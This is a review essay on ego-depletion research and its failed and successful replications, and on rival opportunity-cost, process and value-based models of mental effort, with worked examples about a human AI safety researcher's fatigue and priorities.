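Baumeister thinks the failed replications didn't test the theory, because the experimenters never depleted anyone. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he argues that depletion is a kind of fatigue, so a first task short enough to suit a multilab project can't produce much of it. He says the 2016 organisers rejected every procedure he suggested because they wanted something quick that ran on a computer. He also argues that studies that really tire people nearly always find the effect.

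The complaint has some support in the case of the 2016 study. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, reanalysed the data and found that the depletion group felt barely more tired than the control group (d = 0.07). Dang also noted that people in the depletion group never built a habit of responding to every "e", so they had little to override. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, make the same objection. Hagger and Chatzisarantis reply that people still had to suppress the urge to respond to any "e" under time pressure, and that earlier studies had found depletion with tasks of similar length.

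Dang found one sign of depletion in the 2016 data. Within the depletion group, people who reported more effort on the first task were slower and more erratic on the second, while the control group showed no such pattern. Baumeister reads too much into this when he treats it as evidence that the replication "had actually sort of worked". Dang tested four ratings, and only effort gave this result. Effort was also not assigned within the group, so those who struggled with the complicated rule may simply have been worse at this sort of task. The control group's easy version would have revealed less of that difference.

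The defence is much weaker for the Vohs study. The depletion group rated the first task as far more difficult and effortful than the control group did (d = 1.64). The gap was widest (d = 3.09) among the people who wrote stories without A or N, yet they performed almost identically to the control group afterwards. If exerting self-control causes depletion, these people should have shown it. They felt only slightly more tired than the control group (d = 0.24), and the effect was larger among those who reported more fatigue. A defender can therefore argue that fatigue is what matters, but only by giving up the original claim that a brief act of self-control is enough to cause depletion.

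Englert and Bertrams object more convincingly to the second task. They doubt that guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon measures self-control, because doctors use such questions to detect conditions like dementia and score the answers by how typical they are. They also question whether persisting with an impossible puzzle is good performance, since the sensible response is to stop. Both points seem fair, but the second applies equally to the radish experiment, so using it to defend the theory also weakens the theory's most famous evidence.

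Baumeister's other main argument is that hundreds of published studies found depletion and almost none found the reverse, whereas chance alone should have produced both in equal numbers. But researchers who expect depletion have little reason to submit a result in the opposite direction, and editors have little reason to publish it. Reversals appear when all the laboratories' results are published together. In the 2016 study, three laboratories found a statistically significant effect, one of them in the opposite direction. In the Vohs study, 13 of the 36 laboratories had averages in the opposite direction, though none of those was significant, and only one laboratory had a significant result in the predicted direction.

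Baumeister also complains that an editor made the Vohs team bury its successful analysis in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the paper's abstract reports the result (d = 0.08) and labels it exploratory.

### What the 2025 study changed

The 2025 study by Dang and colleagues gave Baumeister's main claim a proper test by making the first task much harder. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on the task that requires looking away from a flash. They then did a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals and hold back for a few. The effect was three to eight times as large as in the brief-task replications and varied little between samples. Baumeister writes that "the case should be settled" and calls the effect medium or large.

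Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in the Vohs study and has long criticized the strength model, calls the new evidence about as convincing as psychology gets. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for more than a century. The strength model became famous for a more surprising claim, that a few minutes of resisting temptation would weaken self-control in unrelated areas. Some of its supporters had even insisted that depletion was different from fatigue. In Inzlicht's view, the 2025 study doesn't support the many earlier studies that used brief tasks, and researchers would have to test each of their claims again.

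Inzlicht seems to be right about the earlier studies. If ten minutes of self-control is too little to deplete anyone, so is five minutes beside a plate of cookies, and something else must explain the radish result. It could have been chance, annoyance or an unconscious nudge from the experimenter. Baumeister can't blame the failed replications on short tasks and still cite equally short experiments as evidence of depletion.

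Inzlicht does overstate the case in places. He summarizes the replications as finding no effect, omitting Dang's 2021 study, which found a small one. He also says that fatigue usually takes hours to affect performance, but in the 2025 study it took well under an hour. And Baumeister deserves credit for a correct prediction, since supporters of the model had said for years that a more demanding first task would produce a larger effect.

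However, an effect of 0.31 to 0.35 falls between the usual benchmarks for small (0.2) and medium (0.5), so calling it medium or large overstates it. It is also about half the average in the 2010 meta-analysis. The comparison with earlier replications doesn't prove that task length made the difference, because the pairs of tasks differed too. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, used an hour of naming mismatched colours. Dang's 2021 paper cites that experiment as one of two in which an hour or more of effort produced a medium to large effect, which is consistent with the effect building up gradually. The cleanest test would be to assign people at random to 5, 20 or 40 minutes of the same task and see whether the effect grows steadily.

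### A resource or a change in willingness

Researchers still disagree about why performance drops. Baumeister says people protect a limited resource. Inzlicht says tired people become "less willing to exert effort, not unable to". Both accounts predict worse performance after the 2025 study's 40 minutes of hard work, so its result doesn't show which is right. Dang and colleagues had likewise said that their 2021 replication provided little evidence about mechanisms.

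The Vohs study provides the most direct evidence against a change in willingness. In 2012 Inzlicht and Schmeichel proposed that self-control reduces people's motivation for the next task. Vohs and colleagues asked people how motivated they had felt during the second task and how much they had wanted to do well on it, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers (d = 0.04). This counts against a strong version of the proposal, in which even a short task makes people care less about the next, but it is weak evidence about what happens after longer work. The study also found almost no drop in performance, so there was nothing for a loss of motivation to explain. And people may want to do well but still be unwilling to put in the effort.

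Offering incentives doesn't fully separate the two accounts. If a tired group performs as well as a fresh one when paid, the tired group still had the ability. This rules out a fully depleted resource, but the group could have been conserving what remained or been less willing to work without pay. Baumeister also predicts that the paid group would do especially badly on a later task, but people who have just worked extra hard might well be less willing to continue, whether or not they have used up a resource.

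Showing that self-control depends on a resource would require measuring that resource separately from performance, and finding that it falls during self-control and that larger falls predict larger drops in performance. Glucose was the only serious candidate in this literature, and it failed. None of the replications measured another candidate. Without such a measure, the idea of a resource adds little to the observation that people hold back effort after a lot of hard work, and the explanation is simpler without it.

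### Does depletion depend on believing in it?

Another explanation is that depletion affects only people who expect it. Job, Dweck and Walton (2010) asked 60 people whether they thought willpower was limited, for example whether people need rest after hard mental work. The participants then did a letter-crossing task, which was demanding for some of them, followed by a colour-naming task. Only those who believed willpower was limited made more colour-naming errors after the demanding version. The study became famous because it seemed to refute the strength model and because changing one's beliefs about willpower was an attractive remedy.

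Carruth and colleagues noticed that the original analysis seemed to treat 1,440 answers, 24 from each person, as if they came from 1,440 different people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so counting them as independent makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Carruth's team repeated the experiment with 187 people and some changes, such as having them name the colours aloud. They found no depletion overall and no sign that beliefs made a difference.

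Their study could have missed a small effect, since it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.41 or larger. In a larger replication by Vohs and colleagues, about 2,450 people answered questions about willpower, and their answers did not predict who showed depletion. In Dang's 2021 study, which was also larger, people who saw willpower as unlimited were less affected on reaction times, but not on errors, and the link disappeared after the researchers removed people who seemed to be guessing.

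The claim about beliefs is therefore about as uncertain as brief depletion itself. If a few minutes of self-control has almost no effect on anyone, there is little effect for beliefs to change. Beliefs could still influence whether people carry on after hours of work, but these experiments were too short to test that.

### A researcher's working day

An AI safety researcher has little reason to ration small acts of self-control. Ignoring a phone for ten minutes or being polite about a bad review should not noticeably damage the next hour's work. The replications also do not support keeping sweets on the desk as fuel for willpower, though hunger is distracting for other reasons. A researcher who feels exhausted does not need to suspect that a wrong belief about willpower is the cause.

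If the 2025 result carries over to research, someone who has just spent 40 minutes on very demanding work would do worse on a task that needs care and restraint than an equally able, fresh colleague about 59% of the time. That is a good reason to do error-prone work early, such as checking a proof or deciding which data to exclude from an analysis, and to leave routine messages for later. The effect is modest, however, and the experiment measured quick reactions to signals on a screen. Nobody in these studies wrote code, designed an experiment or worked a full day, and the replications did not test whether a break restores performance.

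Tired people can often still do good work when enough depends on it, so getting through a deadline week doesn't show that a researcher can sustain the pace. If fatigue mainly makes people less willing to make an effort, rather than less able, they may begin by skipping tedious checks. A written checklist, or a colleague who asks to see the results, would catch the omission more reliably than a resolution to try harder.

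## The opportunity-cost account of effort

In 2013 Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth, Joseph Kable and Justin Myers proposed what became a leading alternative to the strength model. They argued that the tiredness people feel during a mental task reflects what they are giving up by continuing, rather than the loss of some resource.

The account starts from a limit on how much people can think about at once. Some mental processes can run side by side, so most people can walk and talk at the same time. But the processes that hold several items in mind, make plans or keep attention on a goal can serve very few tasks at a time. A researcher who is using them to check a proof can't also use them to plan a difficult conversation. Checking the proof therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of those processes. Kurzban and colleagues propose that people estimate this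 cost continually, mostly without being aware of it, and feel the result as effort, boredom or fatigue. The feeling is unpleasant and pushes attention towards the better option.

### Three hours of writing

Suppose that at nine in the morning, working on a paper is worth 10 units to a researcher, and the best alternative, answering a collaborator's questions, is worth 7. By noon the researcher has written the important paragraphs and is only polishing them, so further writing is worth 6. The collaborator's questions are still worth 7. In its simplest form, the account says that felt effort rises with this difference:

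value of the best alternative − value of the current task

The difference is −3 at nine and +1 at noon. If the value of writing falls steadily, the two options are equally valuable after two and a quarter hours, and from about then, continuing to write feels like work. The researcher hasn't used anything up. If an editor called at noon with news that made finishing the paper worth 10 again, the feeling should fade at once.

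The value of the alternative can change, although it stays constant here. *Inattention over time-on-task* summarises the account as saying that the value of persisting generally falls with time while the value of switching rises, so both changes can add to tiredness.

### Where the account and the strength model part ways

The opportunity-cost account predicts that a bonus should restore a tired person's performance, because it makes the current task more valuable. Bonuses often do restore performance, but Baumeister's revised theory also allows for this.

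The opportunity-cost account also predicts that work is more tiring when a tempting alternative is within reach, such as a phone full of unread messages. The strength model can also explain this, since ignoring a phone takes self-control. The theories differ more clearly in what they predict once someone takes the phone away. The fatigue should lift immediately if it is a feeling about alternatives, but should take time to fade if it comes from a depleted resource.

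The two accounts also differ on small decisions. Kaj Sotala, in *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, quotes Kurzban and colleagues on how far the older idea had spread. President Obama had told a journalist that he avoided decisions about food and clothes because making decisions wears down the ability to make more. In the opportunity-cost account, choosing a suit takes up attention only while the choice is being made.

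A commenter on Sotala's post suggested a test for someone who always gets home from eight hours of work too exhausted to do anything. This person could leave three hours early tomorrow if they stayed two hours longer today. The commenter expected them to manage the extra hours if they were only weighing alternatives, but not if they had no mental resources left. Another commenter replied that after 14 hours of work, further effort had nearly ruined what they had already done, and that lack of motivation was not the reason. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes a loss of ability, which the simple form of the account does not predict.

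### Experiments on work and leisure

Kool and Botvinick (2014), in *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control*, studied mental work the way economists study paid work. Thirty-three people watched photographs of faces for 40 minutes, with a new face every 1.75 seconds, and could switch between two tasks whenever they liked. In the demanding task, they pressed a button when a face matched the one three steps earlier, and earned about one M&M a minute. In the easy task, they pressed it when they saw a child, which a tone also signaled, and earned nothing.

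One to two weeks later, Kool and Botvinick halved the pay but gave each person enough sweets up front to make up the difference. Someone who had worked for 30 minutes and earned 30 sweets now received 15 at the start and half a sweet a minute, so another 30 minutes of work would again bring the total to 30. But each minute of rest now meant giving up half a sweet instead of a whole one. On average, people rested 29% longer and accepted 6% less income. In a second experiment, with doubled pay and a smaller gift in the later session, people rested 13% less.

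To test whether people simply worked until they were tired and then stopped, a third experiment had 19 people divide up their time in advance, after only two minutes' practice at each task. They responded to pay in the same way, choosing 29% more rest when it fell and 15% less when it rose.

The effects were fairly large (d between 0.58 and 0.80), but each analysis included only 15 to 18 people, so the true effect sizes are uncertain. Kool and Botvinick also excluded people who had spent nearly all their time on one task. In the first experiment, these included 11 of the 33 participants, who had worked for more than 95% of the session and apparently saw little point in resting.

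The results show that people weigh mental work against rest and adjust when the reward for working changes. Kool and Botvinick conclude that people need a larger reward for extra effort when they are already working hard. They suggest that this explains ego depletion, in which people do less after a long spell of compulsory effort. But the experiments can't show whether people rest because they value something else or because hard thinking is unpleasant in itself, and Kool and Botvinick's model fits both explanations equally well.

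*The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs* (Dora, van Hooff and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct test of the account, which varied the value of the alternative to work and measured fatigue. In four preregistered experiments, 430 people repeatedly rated their fatigue and chose between a paid task and unpaid leisure. The more tired people were, the more often they chose leisure. But making the leisure option more or less valuable did not change how tired people became or how often they chose it. An exploratory analysis gave the account more support. In all four experiments, people who said they valued the leisure task more highly got tired faster during work and felt less tired during leisure.

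Dora and colleagues call this cautious support, and *Choices between labor and leisure in lab and life*, a later summary by team member Bijleveld, describes the account as promising. That seems generous, because the experimental manipulation was the real test and it failed. The link with people's own ratings could arise for another reason, for example because people who find memory tasks unpleasant are glad of any escape. The manipulation may also have been too weak to change how much people really valued the leisure task, in which case the account remains largely untested.

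Embrey, Mason and colleagues found a similar split in *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*, which varied the alternative to a demanding task in three experiments. Offering more money for the alternative changed neither how people felt nor how well they worked. Making the alternative more enjoyable affected how much effort and boredom people reported, as the account predicts, but not their speed or accuracy. The published version is titled *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*. Kool and Botvinick had found little sign that people stopped working after making mistakes, but with so few participants they could easily have missed such an effect.

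Some evidence fits the account better. According to Dora's team, *On trading off labor and leisure* (Rom, Katzir and colleagues) shows that having a pleasant alternative does affect whether people keep working. In other experiments, people answered faster and made more mistakes when rewards came quickly, which made their time worth more.

### Phones at work

Phones are a good test of this account because they are a tempting alternative that most people carry all day. In *Labor/leisure decisions in their natural context* (Dora, van Hooff and colleagues, 2020), 112 students could switch freely between a dull memory task and their own phones for about 40 minutes. The task paid 0.8 cents a trial in some blocks and 0.2 cents in others. The students worked on 86% of the trials. The odds that they would pick up the phone were 1.21 times the average when pay was low and 0.83 times the average when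 it was high.

Whether the phone was in airplane mode, which cut off the internet, did not help predict when students switched. This was another failure to find an effect of the alternative's value, although the students knew they would be back online within minutes. Students were, however, about 3.3 times as likely to pick up the phone if a notification had arrived in the previous 20 seconds or so. A message might make the phone more valuable, as the account would suggest, but a sudden noise can also attract attention whatever the message is worth. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and the average student received only about two notifications.

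The team then followed 83 PhD candidates at work for *Fatigue, boredom and objectively measured smartphone use at work* (Dora, van Hooff and colleagues, 2021). The candidates rated their fatigue and boredom every hour while an app recorded their phone use. As expected, they were more likely to pick up the phone when tired or bored, but they reported more fatigue and boredom afterward. If switching to a better option relieves these feelings, their ratings should have gone down.

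A supporter of the account could say that a few minutes with a phone reminds people of what they are missing. That is possible, but it explains the result only after the fact, and the account would have fitted the opposite result at least as well. People may also reach for their phones when they are already getting more tired. Nobody assigned the candidates to use or avoid their phones, so the study can't show that phones caused the fatigue. It does give a researcher some reason to doubt that scrolling is a restful break.

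### From what one has to do to what one wants to do

In 2014 Inzlicht and Schmeichel, with Neil Macrae, proposed a rival explanation called the process model. They divide activities into those people feel obliged to do and those they want to do because they enjoy them or find them meaningful. After a period of obligatory work, people care less about the next obligation and more about something enjoyable. Their attention shifts too, so they notice the smell of coffee but miss an error in their work. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* describes this as a motivational shift towards less demanding and more pleasant tasks, and groups it with Kurzban's account as an alternative to the resource view.

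Neither account relies on a store of willpower, and both predict that a tired researcher who can't face another expense form may happily spend the evening on a hard puzzle. They differ on the role of past effort. In Kurzban's account, people compare the options they have now, and the morning's work matters only if it has changed the value of one of them. In the process model, having done one's duty itself makes leisure more attractive.

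Moving people from one chore to another could help distinguish Kurzban's account from the process model. Suppose someone spends two hours labelling data and then moves to checking references. The new task is also an obligation, but it is clearly more valuable than anything else they could do. They should start almost fresh on the simplest version of Kurzban's account, whereas their reluctance should carry over on the process model. Dang's 2025 study, in which 40 minutes of hard work affected performance on a different task, fits the process model somewhat better. But it didn't measure what participants would rather have been doing, and it fits ordinary fatigue just as well.

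The process model also has a weakness, because what people have to do and what they want to do are often the same thing, especially in work they chose because they care about it. A safety researcher may love a project and also feel obliged to finish it, and the model does not clearly predict whether an hour of that work should increase or satisfy the desire for leisure.

### Tired with nothing better to do

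The most common objection to Kurzban's account is that people get tired even when they have no good alternative. Sotala gives the example of coming home after a long day too exhausted to do anything. If fatigue is the pull of a better option, it is odd that people feel so tired when no option appeals to them.

Commenters suggested that the best alternative might be sleep, or something the person won't admit to wanting, such as a drink with friends instead of work on a personal project. Or every option might look poor, with none clearly best. More generally, they replied that people always have an alternative because they can daydream, plan or worry anywhere, which covers the case of a dull experiment in an empty room. But if any unexplained tiredness can be attributed to a hidden alternative, no result could count against the account. To test it, researchers must specify beforehand what the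 alternative is and how much the person values it, and experiments that do so have had mixed results.

In *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, a commentary published with the 2013 paper, Charney argues that the account reverses cause and effect. In Charney's example, Amy loves chess and can play for hours, while Peter hates it and gives up after ten minutes. Charney says Peter would rather do almost anything else because he finds chess boring, and that the other activities did not make it boring. Kurzban's supporters can answer that Peter gets little out of chess, so almost any alternative is worth more to him. That makes the example consistent with the account, but the account then has to take Peter's dislike of chess as given.

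Cohen and Saling, in another commentary, ask why a task should reliably become harder with repetition. Kurzban and colleagues had argued that a bias towards trying new things protects people from investing too much in a task they have overrated. Cohen and Saling see no reason why people should overrate their current task rather than the alternatives. But people usually choose the option that looks best, and that option is more likely than the others to be one they have overrated. Experience will then tend to lower their estimate of it. However, this can explain only part of why tasks become harder. In one early study, people who multiplied four-digit numbers in their heads for several days found it increasingly hard, even though they presumably knew after the first hour how much they were getting out of it.

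### Which costs feel like effort?

More recently, the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton and the philosopher Richard Holton argue in *When do we experience effort?* (2026) that the account shifts between two meanings of cost. In their first example, someone reads a difficult book for a book club, which is worth 10, instead of watching television, which is worth 5. The reading takes effort at first, but half an hour later the book has become gripping and is worth 15, and the effort has gone. Television is still worth 5, so the opportunity cost has not changed, but it is now smaller relative to the value of reading.

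The second example is cycling up a steep hill to a party. The party is worth 10 and the climb costs 5. Then the cyclist hears that good friends will be there, and later that Beyoncé has arrived, which raises the party's value to 1,000. If effort depended on relative cost, the climb should now feel effortless. But the cyclist's legs still hurt, so effort here seems to depend on the climb's absolute cost.

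One reply is to set aside the hill example, since Kurzban's paper was mainly about mental effort and aching muscles may signal a different kind of cost. Holton and Holton reject this reply because they see no sharp line between physical and mental effort. Their argument would be stronger with a purely mental example, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers in one's head for a prize of a million dollars. This would surely still feel effortful, even if no alternative were worth nearly as much. If so, opportunity cost can't fully explain why mental work feels effortful either.

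Holton and Holton also argue that the account doesn't identify which costs feel effortful. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a teacher's rebuke, and a child who does homework misses a good programme. Both choices have costs, but only the homework feels like an effort. Kurzban's supporters can fairly reply that television makes little use of the mental processes that other tasks compete for. That reply doesn't work for another of the Holtons' examples, a couple in a furious argument. Arguing takes a lot of attention, and both people may know they are upsetting each other and wasting their time, yet it takes effort to stop and none to continue.

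The Holtons' own view is that people feel effort when they resist a signal that prompts them to act, such as hunger, pain, boredom or temptation. Someone who has spent two hours failing to fix a software problem feels effort while resisting the urge to give up. Once they give up, they are still frustrated but no longer feel effort. This view describes the experience well and also covers the argument, where the signal to resist is anger. It explains less about why boredom or temptation arises when it does, which Kurzban's account tries to explain. The Holtons want to drop costs altogether, but they accept that a new reader feels the pull of the television as an opportunity cost. The value of alternatives may therefore still help to explain which signals people have to resist.

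### Too many urgent projects

According to the opportunity-cost account, work should feel harder when the next-best use of the time is worth more. Suppose an AI safety researcher's current experiment is worth 10, an evaluation for another team and an overdue grant report are worth 9 each, and a student's draft is worth 8. The researcher values rest at 2. A colleague is running an equally valuable experiment but has nothing else to do that is worth more than 4. The same hour of work should feel harder for the first researcher, whose next-best option is worth 9.

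Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative, not the sum of all of them, so adding a fifth project worth 8 doesn't raise it. But when several projects are close in value, a small setback in one is enough to make another more valuable. When the experiment stalls and its value drops to 8, the researcher feels drawn to the grant report, and later to the evaluation. Rest would be the best option only if every project fell below 2. The researcher can therefore spend a whole day responding to fatigue by changing tasks, without taking a break.

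Evenings are worse for a researcher who values an hour of rest at 2 and an hour of work at 9, because resting means giving up the more valuable hour. *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* proposes that high opportunity costs are a sign of exhaustion during work and of poor recovery during leisure. That would fit Greenberg's survey, in which many people reported trouble switching off, although Greenberg did not ask them how they valued their time.

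The researcher may be undervaluing rest by counting only its benefit at the time. Suppose three hours off in the evening are worth 2 each, and also make each of the next day's eight working hours worth 1 more. The evening is then worth 14, or almost 5 an hour, which is more than late-night editing worth 4 an hour but less than a project worth 9. If the researcher ignores the next day, rest appears to be worth only 2 an hour, less than the editing. These numbers are invented, and the account does not include an estimate of how much a free evening improves the next day.

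On the relative version of the account, work should feel easy to someone who thinks it could help prevent a catastrophe, because they should value it far more than any alternative. Yet many people who believe this about their work are exhausted. Their other projects may seem just as important, or they may see too little progress to feel the value of their work from hour to hour. Or hard thinking may be tiring in itself, however important its purpose.

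A researcher who starts to tire could first ask whether the task is still the best use of their time, since the tiredness may be a sign that it isn't. If the task is still the best use, a manager can help by making the alternatives less valuable to work on today, for example by agreeing that a grant report can wait until Thursday. This may not make the task feel much easier, because changing the alternatives has had little effect in experiments. Turning off notifications takes almost no effort and has somewhat better support.

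## Value-based accounts: effort as a choice

In value-based accounts, the appeal of mental work depends on its reward, how unpleasant the effort is and the chance that it will achieve anything, as well as on its opportunity cost. On this view, people decide how hard to think in much the same way as they make other everyday choices.

### Self-control as ordinary choice

Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*, make the boldest version of the claim, that "there is nothing unique about self-control". They think a single process can explain it, without the struggle between reason and impulse that people have pictured since Plato. People give each option a subjective value, meaning its worth to them at that moment, and choose the option with the highest value. They call the choice self-control when it serves a goal and a rejected option would have undermined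 that goal.

The subjective value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes:

subjective value = w₁ × attribute₁ + w₂ × attribute₂ + …

The attributes can include pleasure, money and other people's approval, with effort usually counting against an option. The weights (w) vary between people and from moment to moment. Suppose a researcher can either rerun a dull check, which scores 2 for enjoyment and 8 for usefulness, or read a colleague's new paper, which scores 8 and 4. With a weight of 0.6 on enjoyment and 0.4 on usefulness, the check is worth 4.4 and the paper 6.4, so the researcher reads the paper. Then they remember that another team is about to build on the result, and the weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7. Now the check is worth 6.2 and the paper 5.2, so the researcher reruns the check without having suppressed an urge to read.

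Berkman and colleagues add that valuing options takes time and is noisy. Support for each option builds up until the support for one passes a threshold, so the same person may do the check on Monday and skip it on Tuesday. Someone in a hurry decides with less support, which favours the option whose appeal registers fastest. The feeling of an inner struggle may come from attention moving back and forth between options, with each seeming better while the person is thinking about it.

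*The Willpower Paradox* raises a puzzle for the older view, which has to explain how someone can want chocolate more than anything else and, at the same moment, want to stop themselves eating it. Value-based accounts avoid this puzzle because they involve only one comparison of values. But that makes it harder to explain what goes wrong when people give in to temptation, since they have taken what they valued most at the time. The best available answer is that they would have weighed things differently on reflection.

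Brain scans give the account partial support. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated an influential study in which dieters chose foods in a scanner. Eighty people rated 50 foods for taste and healthiness and decided which they would eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how much people wanted a food whether or not they were exercising self-control, as expected if the brain uses a single valuation system. The original study also found a second region that seemed to factor long-term goals into that valuation, but the replication found no strong support for this. However, only 15 of the 80 counted as successful self-controllers, even after the researchers relaxed the criteria, so the replication could easily have missed a difference between people who succeeded at self-control and those who didn't.

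A survey suggests that valuation explains only part of self-control. Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Self-Control Promote Health Behaviors?*, asked people about eight health behaviours, such as flossing and exercise, and asked 633 of them three months later what they had done. People with more self-control did better partly because they saw healthy behaviour as more worthwhile and more within their power, which fits Berkman's claim. But their feelings and old habits also influenced their behaviour less, which looks more like the traditional idea of restraining an impulse.

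### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, had already applied similar reasoning to how hard people think. Their term "control" covers both self-control and mental effort. People have to choose both which task to concentrate on and how intensely. For any given amount of effort, the expected value of control (EVC) is:

EVC = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the effort and the situation × value of that outcome) − cost of the effort

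The symbol Σ means adding up over all the possible outcomes, such as a correct answer and a mistake. The probabilities depend on the effort and also on the situation, which includes the difficulty of the task and the person's own state. The value of an outcome can be positive or negative, and has two parts:

value of an outcome = immediate reward + γ × the best EVC available afterwards

The second part covers what the outcome makes possible. For example, finishing a proof is worth more if it leads to a good next project. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Finally, the cost of effort rises with its intensity. Shenhav and colleagues treat this cost as built into control itself, because people will give up some reward to avoid mentally demanding tasks. People then choose the task and amount of effort with the highest EVC.

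A simple example has only two outcomes, success worth R and failure worth nothing. Effort, e, runs from 0 to 1. The chance of success is ke, where k is control efficacy, or how far the outcome depends on the person's own effort. The cost is ce², so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. This gives:

EVC = Rke − ce²

Extra effort is worthwhile until its gain, Rk, equals its cost, 2ce. The best effort is therefore Rk/2c, capped at 1. With R = 10, c = 8 and k = 0.8, the best effort is 0.5, which brings an expected reward of 4 at a cost of 2. If k falls to 0.2, the best effort is 0.125, which brings an expected reward of 0.25 at a cost of 0.125. Efficacy and effort have both fallen to a quarter, so the net value of working has fallen to a sixteenth, from 2 to 0.125.

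A harder task can also increase effort. Suppose a task succeeds only if effort reaches a certain level, success is worth 5, and c is still 8. Reaching that level is worthwhile as long as it is below about 0.79, where the cost reaches 5. As the task gets harder, the best effort rises to about 0.79 and then drops to zero. Many researchers will recognise this pattern from working harder and harder on a difficult problem and then abandoning it.

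Shenhav and colleagues also proposed that a brain region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex makes this calculation. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* that neuroscientists still disagree about what the region does. The formula could describe people's choices well even if Shenhav and colleagues are wrong about the region.

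### World-scale stakes

The example works because the reward and the cost are similar in size. If a researcher takes the stakes of AI literally and counts eight billion lives at one unit each, with the same costs, the best effort reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as k is above two in a billion. The researcher should then work at maximum effort whether their chance of making the difference is one in a million or one in ten.

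The full formula can justify some rest, because it counts future states and exhaustion today means less work next week. But it would justify rest only as a way of getting more work done, and low efficacy would still not discourage anyone. Discounting the future changes little, since with γ at 0.9 a year, preventing a catastrophe ten years from now keeps about 35% of its value, or 2.8 billion units.

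People don't behave like this. They lose heart when their experiments keep failing, and some who believe the stakes are enormous still procrastinate. The account can therefore describe them only if R is the value they feel, rather than the value they would calculate. Felt value need not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. If it rose by one unit for every tenfold increase in lives, eight billion lives would feel like about 10, and the first example would apply unchanged. That scale is invented, but it shows how someone can sincerely believe that their work might help save everyone and still find it hard to start. Felt value can also come from more immediate things, such as an interesting result or a colleague's thanks.

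### Varying reward and efficacy separately

If the formula is right, people should try less hard when their effort has less influence on the outcome, even if they expect to earn just as much. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*. Participants did the same kind of colour-naming task as in Dang's 2021 replication. Before each word, a cue showed whether the reward was 10 cents or a dollar and whether it depended on performance. On high-efficacy trials, people won the money by answering quickly and correctly, while on low-efficacy trials a weighted coin flip decided whether they won.

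The researchers adjusted the coin flip so that people won about equally often in both conditions. Otherwise, low efficacy would also have meant less money, and either could have explained a drop in effort. In the simple formula, a fixed chance of winning adds the same amount to the payoff at every level of effort, so it doesn't change which level is best.

The first experiment had 21 participants and the second had 44. Correct answers came about 10 milliseconds faster for the larger reward in the first experiment and about 5 milliseconds faster in the second. When performance counted, they came about 15 and 6 milliseconds faster. People did not become less accurate, so they weren't simply rushing.

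Because the formula multiplies R by k, a larger reward should matter only when effort makes a difference. The second experiment fits this closely. Its estimates imply that the dollar sped people up by nearly 10 milliseconds when performance counted and by less than one when it didn't. The first experiment showed a similar but not statistically significant tendency. In a third, with 35 people and four levels each of reward and efficacy, both sped people up, and people were fastest when both were high.

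These differences are tiny. A correct answer in the second experiment took around 650 milliseconds, so people sped up by about 1%. They also knew from a cue exactly how much their performance mattered, whereas a researcher has to guess. The experiments are good evidence that efficacy affects effort from one moment to the next, but they can't show how much efficacy affects effort over months of work.

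In the second experiment, Frömer and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. One signal, the P3b, peaks between a quarter and half a second after the cue. It was larger when either reward or efficacy was high, but the effect of one did not depend on the other. A later signal, the contingent negative variation, builds up just before the word appears. Reward had a bigger effect on both this signal and people's speed when efficacy was high. Frömer and colleagues conclude that the brain evaluates reward and efficacy separately before combining them to set the level of effort.

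That is plausible, and stronger signals did go with faster and more accurate answers. But the evidence that the later signal combined reward and efficacy was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the lack of such evidence in the earlier signal could be due to chance. Frömer and colleagues also predicted, wrongly, that people's pupils would widen when reward or efficacy was high. Reward made no difference, and pupils were smaller when efficacy was high. The researchers reasonably take this to mean that general arousal doesn't explain their other results.

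### Could lasting low efficacy lead to burnout?

In these experiments, low efficacy lasted for a single word. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, model it as a lasting belief. They add a term to the expected value of control that represents how much people think their effort affects the result. In one task they modelled, a person memorises up to eight features of a pattern and then picks the pattern out from similar ones. Someone who doubts that effort matters expects little from each extra feature, so they memorise fewer. They then make more mistakes, because the features do matter, and those mistakes seem to confirm their doubt.

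The idea resembles learned helplessness, a theory that people and animals become passive after repeated bad events they cannot control. Stolicyn and colleagues used simulations, without testing new participants, to see whether a weaker belief in control, less sensitivity to reward and a stronger dislike of bad outcomes could explain the errors and slow responses in published studies of depression. Such simulations can show that an explanation would work, but not that it is correct, since different changes in motivation can lead to the same errors.

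The simple formula doesn't explain the exhaustion in burnout. One of burnout's three dimensions is the sense of getting nothing done, which resembles low efficacy, but in the formula people with low efficacy work less, which should leave them rested. Exhaustion makes more sense if something keeps their effort high after efficacy has fallen, such as a deadline, a demanding manager or a sense of duty. In the earlier example with k at 0.2, the best effort was 0.125. Someone who keeps working at 0.5 can expect a reward of 1 at a cost of 2, so working leaves them worse off. Months of that could plausibly leave a person both tired and cynical.

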